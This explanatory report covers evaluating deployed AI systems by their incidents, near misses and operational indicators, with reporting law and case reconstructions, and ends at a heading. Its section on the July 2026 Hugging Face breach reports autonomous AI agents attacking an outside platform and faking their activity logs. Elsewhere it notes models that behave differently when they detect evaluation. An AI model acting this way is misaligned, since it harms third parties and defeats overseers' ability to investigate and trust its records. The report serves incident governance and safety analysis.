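# Evaluating Deployed AI Systems by Their Incidents, Near Misses and Operational Indicators

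## What incident-based evaluation measures, and why accuracy is not enough

Incident-based evaluation judges an AI system by what happens once people use it. Evaluators look at the harm the system contributed to, the harm that was averted, and the everyday records of how staff handled its output. The method comes from older industries. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, drew on nine of them in the United States, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare, and judged that incident investigation and analysis remain immature in AI.

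A hypothetical but ordinary case shows why incident-based evaluation is needed. A hospital installs a model that warns when a patient is likely to deteriorate within hours, and the model does well on the hospital's past records. On the ward, the warnings go to one shared pager, most of them are false, and the night staff get used to silencing it. Then a correct warning goes unanswered for three hours, and the patient ends up in intensive care.

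When people say such a model "does well", they are usually relying on four measures. Suppose the hospital tested it on 10,000 past stays, of which 200 ended in deterioration.

- **Sensitivity** is the share of real cases that the model flags. If it flags 160 of the 200, sensitivity is 80%.
- **Specificity** is the share of non-cases that it leaves alone. If it stays silent on 8,820 of the other 9,800 stays, specificity is 90%.
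- **Positive predictive value (PPV)** is the share of alerts that turn out to be correct. The model raised 160 true alerts and 980 false ones, so PPV is 160 out of 1,140, or about 14%.
- **AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is a perfect ranking. The first three measures change with the score at which the hospital sets the alarm, and AUROC does not.

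All four use only two facts about each stay, the model's score and the outcome. Neither fact shows who, if anyone, received the alert. Unless the testers fix a time window, an alert ten minutes before a collapse counts the same as one six hours before. The results also don't distinguish between a nurse who examines the patient, one who phones a doctor and one who carries on with the medication round. Patients whom nobody connected to a monitor are not among the 10,000 stays, so the model's failure to flag them does not count as a miss.

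The unit under evaluation is the model together with its users and the equipment and procedures around it, such as the pager, the rota and the rule about when to call a doctor, so the same model can pass in one hospital and fail in another. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out that AI models often sit inside larger systems and workflows, and that benchmarks, the most common evaluation tool, do not currently measure some of the cases this creates. Investigators need records of both the model and its surroundings. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) ask for technical context, such as user interactions and changes in permissions, and organisational context, such as documented safeguards,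 oversight structures and escalation pathways.

### The vocabulary of a failure

The ward case illustrates most of the terms evaluators use. A *failure pathway* is the sequence of technical and human steps that leads from an AI output, or a missing one, to harm. In this case, it runs from a correct alert through a silenced pager to three hours without treatment. A *barrier* is any check, person or technical limit that could have stopped that sequence, such as a second alarm at the nurses' station. Rao and colleagues use "barrier" to mean an obstacle to good monitoring, which can confuse anyone who reads their work alongside the safety literature.

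*Escalation* means passing a case to a person or body with the authority to act on it, as when a nurse calls the on-call doctor. An *override* happens when a person rejects, changes or stops an AI recommendation or action, as when a nurse checks the patient and cancels the alert. Failing to hear the pager is not an override, though a poorly kept log could record the two the same way. A *corrective action* is a change made after an incident to keep it from happening again, such as giving each nurse a separate pager.

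The remaining terms, *incident*, *near miss* and *hazard*, are harder, because the main sources disagree about them.

*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), defines an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The harm may be to people's health (including mental health), the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. The definition covers misuse and use outside the intended purpose. An event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to such harm, but has not, is an AI hazard, and an explanatory note classes near misses as hazards. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and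 Rispal, 2025) keeps both definitions and builds a reporting scheme on them.

Wei and Heim use a different working definition, which is "effects-based" and includes every event that caused harm or could have caused it, so a near miss is an incident. They use "hazard" only for a condition of the system that exists before any event. They claim that the definition captures most events of interest and agrees with the safety science literature, but not that it is ideal or ready for practical use.

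Suppose a doctor happens to walk past and notices the patient in time. The OECD's definition would make this a hazard, while Wei and Heim's would make it an incident. The choice of definition can change the number of incidents several-fold. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study by Mansouri and colleagues in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm and less than 1% caused major harm. Counting only events that caused harm would exclude about four in five of those reports. They also cite an estimate that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harm events, whereas the study had roughly five no-harm reports for each report of harm. Both ratios come from healthcare in general and need checking before anyone applies them to AI systems.

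Other bodies fall on both sides. Sidhu and colleagues compare several definitions:

- The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, accepts an alleged "harm or near harm event", and the AIAAIC Repository, a similar collection, also takes events that could cause harm.
- The EU AI Act defines only a "serious incident", which rests mainly on harm that has occurred.
- California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, defines a "critical safety incident". The term covers some events without realised harm, such as a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act adopts the same definition.

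There are reasons both to exclude near misses and to include them. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents and what they reveal about corporate disclosures, applies the OECD split and excludes anything short of harm that occurred, which gives it a cleaner count of realised damage. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) points to sectors that use near misses. The Basel II banking rules treat near-miss data as an input to risk management, and the international civil aviation rules require near misses to be investigated without assigning blame.

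The disagreement is manageable for someone evaluating a single deployed system, provided the register keeps the categories separate. An incident is an event in which the AI system in use caused or contributed to harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, because of a safeguard or luck. A hazard, in Wei and Heim's sense, is the condition behind either, such as the shared pager on a quiet night. Separate counts of incidents and near misses can be added if someone needs the broader total, but splitting a merged total requires going back to the cases.

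Evaluators who agree on what an incident is can still disagree on how many occurred. Sidhu and colleagues list as an unsolved problem whether a recurring failure, or one model harming people across many deployments, is one incident or many. *Whose Risks Count?* treats one harmful event or one continuous episode as a single incident and assigns later investigations, lawsuits and recalls to it. Other rules are defensible, but an evaluator has to choose a rule before counting.

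### Pre-deployment testing and drift monitoring

Pre-deployment tests run mostly under controlled conditions and can cover the failures their designers anticipated. According to Rao and colleagues, tests are also limited because an AI system may behave differently when given the same input twice, and because some models have detected that they were being evaluated and may therefore act differently in use. Unlike incident evidence, however, testing can find a fault before it affects anyone. Records from use can improve the next round of tests.

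Drift monitoring also takes place after release, so it is easier to confuse with incident-based evaluation. It tracks whether a model's input data or performance has moved away from an earlier baseline. Checking performance requires knowing the right answers, or labels, and Rao and colleagues cite work by Dolin and colleagues which found that these are often late, costly or unavailable once a system is in use. In the ward case, a drift monitor could have given no warning, because the patients and the scores had not changed. Conversely, a new laboratory instrument may shift the model's inputs and set off a drift warning although no patient comes to harm, and the evaluator then has a hazard to record.

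### What NIST found about monitoring practice

NIST AI 800-4, published in March 2026, is a survey of how far the field has got with monitoring after release. Staff of NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation began with 23 papers and drafted categories from them. They held three workshops in April and May 2025, for federal agencies, outside experts and a wider consortium, and extended the literature review to 87 papers. Two reviewers then sorted the workshop remarks by theme. (The document puts attendance at over 250, though the figures it gives for the three sessions, 33, 26 and 157, add up to 216.)

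The result is six categories of monitoring, each with its own question:

- **Functionality:** does the system continue to work as intended?
- **Operational:** does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure?
- **Human factors:** is it transparent to people, and of high quality?
- **Security:** is it secure against attacks and misuse?
- **Compliance:** does it adhere to the relevant regulations and directives?
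- **Large-scale impacts:** does it promote human flourishing?

The silenced pager belongs mostly under human factors. That category made up a larger share of workshop participants' remarks than of the literature, and Rao and colleagues suggest that it may be relatively underexplored. They treat incident monitoring as a method that applies across all six categories, not as a separate category, which seems right because an incident can begin in any of them.

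Rao and colleagues list a lack of trusted guidelines or standards for monitoring methods and tools among the gaps that affect every category. Participants were often unsure what to measure. They also found guidance on incident reporting and response inadequate, and one said the plan was unclear once somebody had detected an anomaly. Existing incident databases do not fill the gap because each uses its own criteria, and another participant said that current incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. These findings are evidence of what practitioners experience, but the document does not estimate how many organisations lack a working procedure. The staff worked from notes, and the two smaller sessions were by invitation.

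### The indicators

Evaluators have no common standard, so they have to assemble their own set of indicators. The table lists the usual candidates. *Alert burden* is the number of alerts a responder must handle in a given period, and the work they cause. *Coverage* is the share of relevant events that the system, or the monitoring of it, can observe. *Closure* is the recorded completion of a corrective action, whether or not there is evidence that the action worked. *Exposure* is the amount of use in which an incident could have occurred. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that, without accounting for exposure, more harmful AI systems can look the same as more widely deployed ones, and it proposes estimating exposure and harm separately.

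| Indicator | Question it answers | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Positive predictive value | What share of alerts turn out to be correct? | All alerts, each with a later finding on whether the event was real |
| Alert burden | How many alerts must a responder handle in a given period, and how much work do they cause? | Alert log, staffing records, time spent per alert |
| Missed events | How many real events drew no alert? | A record of events from a source independent of the system, matched to the alert log |
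| Coverage | What share of relevant events could the system or its monitors have observed? | An estimate of all relevant events, and a list of the places, hours and users outside observation |
| Time to detect | How long after a failure began did someone discover it? | Time of onset, often reconstructed later, and time of discovery |
| Time to mitigate | How long after a failure began did its effects end? | Time of onset and time at which the effects ended |
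| Escalation delay | How long did a case wait before it reached someone with authority to act? | Times of the alert, the first response and the handover |
| Override rate | What share of AI recommendations or actions do people reject, change or stop? | Log of recommendations and actions with the human response to each, and preferably the reason |
| Review backlog | How many reported incidents and near misses still await review, and for how long? | Incident register with dates of report and review |
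| Closure rate | What share of corrective actions have a recorded completion? | Register of actions with owner, due date and completion date |
| Recurrence | Do similar events continue after a corrective action? | Later incidents and near misses, sorted by failure pathway |
| Incident and near-miss rates | How often do such events occur for a given amount of use? | Counts under one fixed definition, and exposure in miles, cases or agent runs |

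## How incidents and near misses enter the record

An event reaches an incident record in five steps. A person or a monitoring system detects it, somebody reports it, and a reviewer screens the report against a threshold, classifies it and stores it. Events drop out at every step, and the missing events tend to differ from the recorded ones.

In August 2026 the Australian broadcaster ABC reported on a patient whose urologist used an AI scribe, software that listens to an appointment and writes the notes. The scribe had falsely written in her medical record that she took illegal drugs. Five weeks later, the AI Incident Database's front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, listed the story as incident 1695.

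An error enters the record only if someone notices it. An invented sentence in a medical note looks much like a true one, and if neither doctor nor patient reads the note closely, no one records the error. Records therefore over-represent failures that interrupt someone's work. Sometimes no single party can see the whole event. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) applied eight escalation criteria to ten AI incidents. They point out that a developer may see its model helping someone with a weapon and never learn whether anyone was harmed, because the harm happens outside the developer's systems.

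The next step is to report the error, but a doctor who spots the false sentence will probably just delete it and see the next patient. This protects the patient but erases the evidence, unless the software keeps the earlier draft.

Screening events one at a time can remove those that are serious only when counted together. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Grok, an AI model that generated about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at its peak. A single image might score 2 or 3 on a five-level severity scale, while the whole set reaches 4 or 5. A reviewer who screens each image against a threshold of 4 would discard all of them.

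Classifying an incident leaves out any information the form has no field for. In the same exercise, emotional dependence and loss of dignity did not fit the severity descriptions, so two cases that regulators had treated as severe were rated level 3 in several categories. The scale had no way to combine those ratings. Harm that builds up slowly across many users also has no start date to enter.

The way a register stores incidents can distort the record. In October 2022, the Kansas station KWCH published a news story about a police lieutenant who used a licence-plate reader system to track his wife. The AI Incident Database lists that story under 16 September 2026, so anyone who counts by listing date puts the event in the wrong year. A register needs separate fields for when an event happened, when it was discovered and when it was reported. It also needs the model version and the original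 logs, which many systems overwrite after a few weeks.

### Comparing the channels

Each reporting channel has its own blind spots.

| Channel | What it tends to catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Automated monitors | Events that someone wrote a rule for, at any hour: outages, blocked commands, repeated errors | Plausible but wrong outputs, and anything that happens outside the logged system |
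| Staff reports | Caught errors, workarounds, and the circumstances around them | Failures that staff have come to regard as normal, or are afraid to report |
| User complaints | Harm visible mainly to the person affected, such as a false entry in her own record | People who do not know that AI was involved or where to complain |
| Outside researchers | Faults they can reproduce, often across many users | Failures that depend on local staffing and procedures |
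| The press | Severe or unusual harm, especially with a named victim or a court case | Near misses, routine errors and harm that stays private |
| Mandatory reports | Severe events at the organisations the law covers | Everything below the threshold |

Evidence from other industries favours using several reporting channels at once. Wei and Heim cite an emergency-room study in which staff reports most often identified new incidents, but patients, families and risk managers also helped. They also cite US records of collisions between aircraft and wildlife. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of those reports and added information to another 7% that duplicated reports from elsewhere. Because a second report of a known event can add information, the evaluator should attach it to the existing entry, note its source, and count the event once.

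Rishi Bommasani, of a Stanford University group that tracks transparency in AI, told CalMatters (2025) that only three of the 13 companies his group had studied regularly carried out incident reports. When a model's weights are openly published, anyone can run it on their own machines, where the original developer can't see what happens. For this reason, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that reporting should cover the whole supply chain of a deployment. In a hospital deployment, for example, an evaluator would ask the hospital, the software vendor and the model developer separately for their records.

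### Internal logs and public collections

An organisation's own log can include exact times, near misses and the amount of use, which an evaluator needs for almost every indicator. But the organisation decides what to record, and outsiders can seldom check the log.

Public collections are open to anyone and depend largely on what journalists cover. Of the five most recent entries on the AI Incident Database's front page in September 2026, four linked to news outlets and one to a district attorney's press release. Members of the public submit cases to the database, and its editors filter them. The OECD's AI Incident Monitor instead crawls the web for media reports and classifies them, according to Wei and Heim. The silenced pager on the hospital ward would appear in neither collection unless the family went to court or to a newspaper.

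Wei and Heim also judge that the independent databases often lack the information needed for safety learning and have too little backing from industry and government. They contrast these databases with a directory of US dam incidents that draws on several federal programmes, dam engineers, professional organisations and private collections. No AI database yet has support of that kind.

Public collections are most useful for finding out how systems fail. A hospital about to buy an AI scribe can read incident 1695 and ask the vendor how a patient would get a false statement corrected. The hospital cannot conclude that a scribe with no entries is safer than one with three, since the second may have more users or a more persistent local reporter. Yearly totals from these collections also depend on how many people use the systems and how thoroughly incidents are reported.

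### Capturing near misses

Near misses rarely make the news, so evaluators have to look for them in internal records. Most near misses come from caught errors, blocked actions and human takeovers.

A caught error usually leaves a record only if the person who caught it writes something down. A pharmacist who corrects a tenfold overdose in an AI-drafted prescription has averted serious harm, but the pharmacy system may show only an edited number. An "AI error" button beside the edit would let the pharmacist record the case with one click. Blocked actions are easier to find because the software that blocks an agent's command can log the time, the command and the rule. An agent may try the same forbidden command 400 times in an hour, so it makes sense to log every attempt but open only one near-miss entry. A vehicle can also log a human takeover automatically, but drivers take over for comfort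 as well as for safety, so someone has to replay the recording and judge whether a collision would have followed.

A working test for all of these cases is to ask which barrier stopped the event and whether it would do so again. The reviewer first imagines the event without the barrier. If no harm could plausibly have followed, the event was not a near miss. Otherwise, the reviewer names the barrier and examines what it depended on.

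- An agent tries to delete a customer database and its permissions do not allow it. The same limit will hold next time, provided that every copy of the agent runs with the same permissions, and somebody should check that it does.
- The pharmacist catches the overdose on a quiet Tuesday. The barrier was one person's attention, and it may well fail when she has three times as many prescriptions to check.
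- A doctor happens to walk past the bed of the deteriorating patient. Nobody can name a barrier. Luck stopped the event, and the hospital should investigate it with the urgency it would give to an incident.

A weakness of the test is that reviewers must judge what would have happened, and they will sometimes disagree. Two reviewers can score each serious case separately and record any disagreement. They should also score actual and potential harm in separate fields. One case that Gomez and colleagues tested, an exposed database on a platform for AI agents, rated 2 or 3 for the harm that occurred and 4 or 5 for what could have followed if someone had exploited it. With only the first score on file, the case would look routine. Their criteria add the useful question of whether the same failure could affect other systems.

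### Confidential reporting without punishment

People report their own mistakes more readily when nobody can use the report against them. US aviation has relied on this for decades. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can report an error confidentially to NASA, which cannot fine them or suspend their licences and removes identifying details before sharing the report. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), generally waives penalties for unintended violations that are reported promptly, but not for accidents or crimes. Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary programmes that the FAA maintains for different groups of aviation workers.

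For a similar scheme to work in AI, the body that receives reports would need to be separate from the body that punishes. Wei and Heim found that systems designed both to learn from incidents and to hold companies accountable are rare, because the two goals require opposite designs. Victims and regulators would then need another route to accountability, or the scheme would protect negligent companies.

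Anonymity would be harder to achieve than in aviation. There are many airline pilots but only a handful of companies that build the most advanced models, so a description of an incident may identify the company even without its name. Protection would therefore have to come from a legal promise about penalties. Employees also need protection from their employers. California's SB 53 forbids developers of the most advanced models to retaliate against certain employees who disclose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. A report of an ordinary near miss is unlikely to meet either condition.

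Finally, the people who receive the reports must understand them and give useful feedback. Pilots can see that their accounts lead to warnings for other crews. A hospital can do something similar on a small scale by keeping its AI incident register separate from staff appraisals and telling the ward each month what it has changed in response to reports.

### Legal thresholds and deadlines

Mandatory reporting covers companies that would otherwise not report, but the wording of each law determines what goes into the data. The table compares three laws. The European deadlines come from the text adopted in 2024.

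| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | The same |
| What they must report | A "serious incident", which nearly always means harm that has occurred | Four kinds of "critical safety incident", three of which require harm | The same |
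| Ordinary deadline | 15 days after becoming aware | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after a determination, or after learning facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Shorter deadline | 10 days for a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours on the same condition |
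| Start | 2 August 2026 in the 2024 text; see below | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

The EU changed some of the AI Act's start dates when it amended the act in July 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for most Chapter III duties on stand-alone high-risk systems. The National Law Review adds 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Article 73's reporting duty is in Chapter IX, so a delay to Chapter III does not by itself move it. But Chapter III also contains the rules that decide which systems count as high-risk, so it is unclear how much Article 73 can cover before December 2027. Providers should check the start dates in the amended Article 113 before assuming that the duty already binds them or that it can wait. The National Law Review notes that the separate duties for general-purpose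 models, including reporting, were not delayed.

California's definition excludes most events. The enacted text of SB 53, the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), lists unauthorised access to a model's weights that causes death or bodily injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, and the deception of a developer described earlier. A risk is "catastrophic" only if a single incident could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in damage. Gomez and colleagues note that this leaves a gap for moderately severe harm. They prefer the approach of the EU's rules on digital resilience in finance, which use several smaller thresholds, such as 10% of users affected or an outage of more than 24 hours, and require firms to group related incidents that share a root cause.

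A developer that reports an incident within 72 hours will often not know its cause. Both state laws allow it to file an amended report when it learns more, but neither requires one. California's form covers only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the event involved internal use of the model, which is too little to reconstruct how the failure happened. The laws also start the reporting period at different points. Under New York State Senate bill S. 8828, which contains the amended RAISE Act, the 72 hours start once a developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, so a company cannot gain time by postponing its formal conclusion. California counts from the discovery of a "critical safety incident", which leaves more room to argue about when discovery took place.

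Members of the public can also submit reports to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) through a confidential portal, which its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes. According to the section of the code that Counsel Stack reproduces, the reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and Cal OES will publish an anonymised, aggregated summary each year from January 2027. If the first summary shows no incidents, that could mean that none occurred, that none met the definition or that companies failed to report them.

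### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 a real incident tested the California definition. Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed on 16 July that it had detected a serious breach carried out by an autonomous AI agent. The public learned whose agents were responsible five days later, when OpenAI revealed that they ran on two of its models, one of them unreleased, and had acted in unanticipated ways during an internal test. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) gives this sequence of events.

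On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the event "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, quoted him and a spokesperson who said the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

Arnold and Llerena had already tested the breach against the definition. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, which ruled out the three harm-based categories. The remaining category, deception, applies only if every part of its definition is met. They considered it arguable that the models had deceived OpenAI and that this had happened outside a test designed to provoke it. They thought the increase in catastrophic risk would be the hardest part to establish.

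Some of the evidence on deception came later. According to Mission Local, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reported in late August that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. This strengthens the case for deception but adds little evidence that the condition on catastrophic risk was met. It also supports Arnold and Llerena's main complaint, that the law requires a company, before it reports, to answer questions that only an investigation can settle.

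The breach was an incident under the definition used for a deployed system's register, because the agents were running and harmed an outside company. One of the models was unreleased and both were under test, so the register should include internal use to capture incidents like this one.

The investigation that followed was voluntary, so OpenAI could limit its scope. Mission Local reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI research centre, could examine 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, they also agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. As a result, their account explains what the agents did much better than it explains which barriers failed and why. Reuters added to the record by linking OpenAI to an earlier incident, in May, in which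 agents had hijacked a German website.

### What GovAI proposes

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, uses the breach to argue for seven changes. GovAI notes that OpenAI notified EU authorities, but that the European rules require neither an independent investigation nor routine sharing of lessons with other developers.

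GovAI proposes widening mandatory reporting to include near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Under those rules, companies would have had to report the Hugging Face breach without any need to argue about deception.

Two of GovAI's other recommendations would improve the evidence. More reliable attribution would help victims find out whose agent had entered their systems, and a rule on which data developers must preserve would keep logs available for investigators. GovAI also recommends pilot "safe harbor" arrangements, which would legally protect companies that report early and candidly. Of the seven recommendations, this is the closest to the aviation model.

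The remaining proposals deal with what happens after a report. Independent investigators would examine sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, and developers would have to plan fixes. Someone would then check that the developers had carried out the fixes and that the lessons had reached the rest of the industry. These duties would have mattered more in the Hugging Face case than a duty to report, because OpenAI disclosed the breach voluntarily but outsiders still could not examine its safeguards.

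### The cost of wider reporting

The usual objection to broad reporting duties is that they overwhelm recipients with trivial reports and take engineers away from fixing the problem. Suppose an agency receives 50 reports of harm a year and the law then adds near misses. The ratio in the hospital study described earlier, five no-harm reports to each report of harm, would add 250 reports a year. The estimate of 300 near misses per harm event would add 15,000. If each takes two hours to read, 250 reports would take about a third of one reviewer's working year, and 15,000 would require about 19 reviewers. Nobody knows which ratio is closer for advanced AI models, and an agency that underestimates the number of reports will build up a backlog.

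Concerns about cost have already shaped the law. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, SB 53's backers responded to opposition by dropping a requirement for independent audits and raising the revenue threshold for a "large" developer from $100 million to $500 million. The cost objection is weaker against the current law, because California's problem is too few reports. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee on privacy and consumer protection, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

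Arnold and Llerena suggest ways to keep the burden down. Companies could put most events in periodic reports, with fast deadlines only for the most severe. If writing a full report would interfere with containing the damage, a company could send a short notice first and the details later. Companies could also anonymise and combine minor cases. These measures would mean fewer urgent reports, but someone would still have to read the periodic ones.

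A company could use the barrier test to decide which near misses to report individually. It could immediately report any near miss that might have caused severe harm and was stopped only by luck or one person's attention, and send periodic counts of the rest. But the company would be judging its own barriers and would have reason to call them reliable. The agency would therefore need the power to draw a random sample from the company's internal register and repeat the test.

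## Reconstructing the path from an AI output to harm

An incident report usually describes the harm and whatever seemed to set it off. Reconstruction fills in the steps between the two: who received the output, what each person knew at the time, and which barriers held. Investigators do the work in roughly this order:

1. Preserve the evidence before anyone installs a fix. That means the input, the output, the exact model version, settings such as alert thresholds and permissions, and the messages people received, in the form in which they saw them.
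2. Build a timeline, with a time and a source for every event. Clocks on cameras, phones and dispatch systems can differ by a minute or more, so investigators line them up on an event that appears in all of them.
3. List the barriers, including those that worked and those that existed only in a written procedure.
4. Take the barriers one at a time and ask what would have happened if that one had worked and everything else had stayed the same.
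5. Code the contributing factors under a fixed scheme, so that someone can later compare this incident with others.
6. Write down what remains unknown and which record would settle it.

Preserving evidence is the only step that cannot be delayed. Agents can tamper with their own logs, as in the Hugging Face breach, so investigators need a copy that the agent had no permission to edit. The evidence may also have to last for years. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) describes an algorithm that set home-care hours for disabled people in Arkansas and got them wrong for more than 19% of beneficiaries. People complained, but neither the agency nor the vendor found the error until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software. If the vendor had replaced the software before then, there might have been nothing to inspect.

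### The alert at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was waiting with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, for a ride home after football practice. He had a bag of Doritos. The school's cameras feed video to Omnilert's Gun Detect, software that searches for objects resembling firearms, and it flagged what he was holding. Police began to arrive nineteen minutes after the alert. Officers with drawn guns handcuffed and searched the students, and found no weapon.

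Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the main times. Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated and reported in November 2025, and The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, covered its findings in detail. Four students sued the school district, the police and Omnilert on 17 November 2026. IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* gives further times and settings from their complaint, whose claims no court has yet tested.

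| Time (p.m.) | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Just before 7:04 | The software flags the object, and Omnilert's monitoring staff look at the image and forward it | Lawsuit, vendor |
| 7:04 | The alert goes out for review. Five school staff and ten police staff receive it | District, inspector general |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two district safety officials and a police liaison review the alert and cancel it | District |
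| Soon after | An automated cancellation notice goes to everyone who received the alert | Lawsuit, vendor |
| Unknown | The principal opens the alert on a phone, watches the video and enlarges the image | Inspector general |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school | District |
| Unknown | The resource officer calls the local precinct, because it is after school hours | District |
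| 7:21 | The police dispatch officers | Lawsuit |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, in response to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon" | District |
| Later | The principal notices the cancellation, after police say that they have cleared the grounds | Inspector general |

The correct assessment was available 17 minutes before the first officer arrived, but it did not reach the people who acted. The message they received had become more certain as it was passed along. The software had produced a probability, 90% according to the complaint, but by 7:23 the message was that a person had a weapon.

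An accuracy log would record the evening as one false positive, an alert with no gun present, even though police pointed guns at teenagers. The entry would be the same if the principal had read the cancellation and gone home, because the difference arose after the software had finished its work. The harm required both the false positive and a notification channel in which the cancellation went unseen.

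### Testing the barriers one by one

| Barrier | What happened | If it had worked |
|---|---|---|
| The software's alert threshold | The object scored above it | No alert |
| Omnilert's monitoring staff | They forwarded the image | No alert at the school |
| The district's reviewers | They cancelled the alert within about two minutes | They did their job |
| The cancellation notice | The principal overlooked it | She would probably not have called anyone |
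| The expectation that administrators deal with the central safety office | The principal called the resource officer | The office could have told her that the alert was dead |
| The resource officer and the precinct | They passed the report on and sent officers | A check of the alert's status would have ended the matter |
| The officers' own look at the image | The lawsuit alleges that they had it and did not review it | Unclear |

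The entries in the last column are judgements, and some are more certain than others. A status check at the precinct would very likely have worked, because the cancellation had been on the system for more than ten minutes. It is much harder to say what the officers would have done after studying the image. Omnilert's staff had looked at it and passed it on, while the district's reviewers saw no threat. Police showed the image to Allen, who told The Banner that "it looked like a bag of chips".

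Nobody has published when the principal first opened the alert. The inspector general's account mentions that the principal tried to contact safety staff, but not whether she did so before 7:17. The resource officer's exact words to the precinct are also missing, and there is no explanation of why ten police officials who received the alert, and presumably its cancellation, did not stop the dispatch. Message logs from the phones and the recording of the call to the precinct would settle most of these questions.

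It is unclear whether the principal knew about the cancellation, which matters a good deal to the lawsuit. The students' lawyer, in WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, accuses her of overriding it. The district says she did not know about it. If she had not seen the cancellation, she could not have overridden it, and the fault lies more with the notice than with her judgement.

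### The inspector general's findings, and the replies

The inspector general concluded that the software had reacted to the position and angle of the student's hand, which held an item near hip or pocket level, and not to the bag alone. Omnilert's spokesperson had earlier attributed the alert to lighting on the bag and other problems with the image. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, reports that the finding included both the hand movements and the object's reflective properties, so the two explanations may be compatible.

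The more useful findings concern the text message announcing that an alert has been cancelled. A user who enlarged the image or watched the video on a phone could miss the message, and the principal had done both. Matthews also reports that weak school procedures let cancelled alerts reach police as potential live threats. According to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, the district loses control over the alert notifications once police are involved.

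Investigators heard that administrators had received in-person training before the system went live. They could not confirm it, because nobody supplied attendance logs.

The inspector general found that Omnilert's monitoring stage, one of the barriers before the cancellation, had filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged. Of the alerts that reached the district over two years, fewer than 1% required anyone to notify police. Passing an image on to the school was therefore routine and almost never led to an armed response.

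The office also found no bias, reasoning that the software assesses objects and does not consider a person's race or gender. Allen's grandfather disputes this. The finding covers only what goes into the software, and showing whether the results are even would require comparing false alerts across groups of students. The grandfather has also questioned whether the principal would have called the police about white students, which no test of the software could answer.

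The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, have staff use the Omnilert app instead of text messages so that everyone sees the same format, and train school executives and police twice a year. The district said it would adopt the recommendations and that the report affirmed its internal review. It had already retrained all administrators and its police partners that November.

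In the first days, both organisations had defended the system. The superintendent told CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school* that the program "did what it was supposed to do", and Omnilert said that it had "operated as designed". A year later, in its reply to the lawsuit, Omnilert apologised to the students and said that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". It defended sending anything that could be a firearm to human reviewers, since missing a real gun is the worst outcome. (The company faces another lawsuit over a gun that its system allegedly failed to detect at Antioch High School in Nashville.)

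"Operated as designed" fairly describes the detection and the first review, but the design also sent the cancellation as a separate text message and left the original image unchanged. Retraining relies on people remembering to look for that message. Putting the word "cancelled" across the image would have relied less on memory, and the word would have appeared in the screenshot that, according to the complaint, the principal took and sent.

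### Layered barriers

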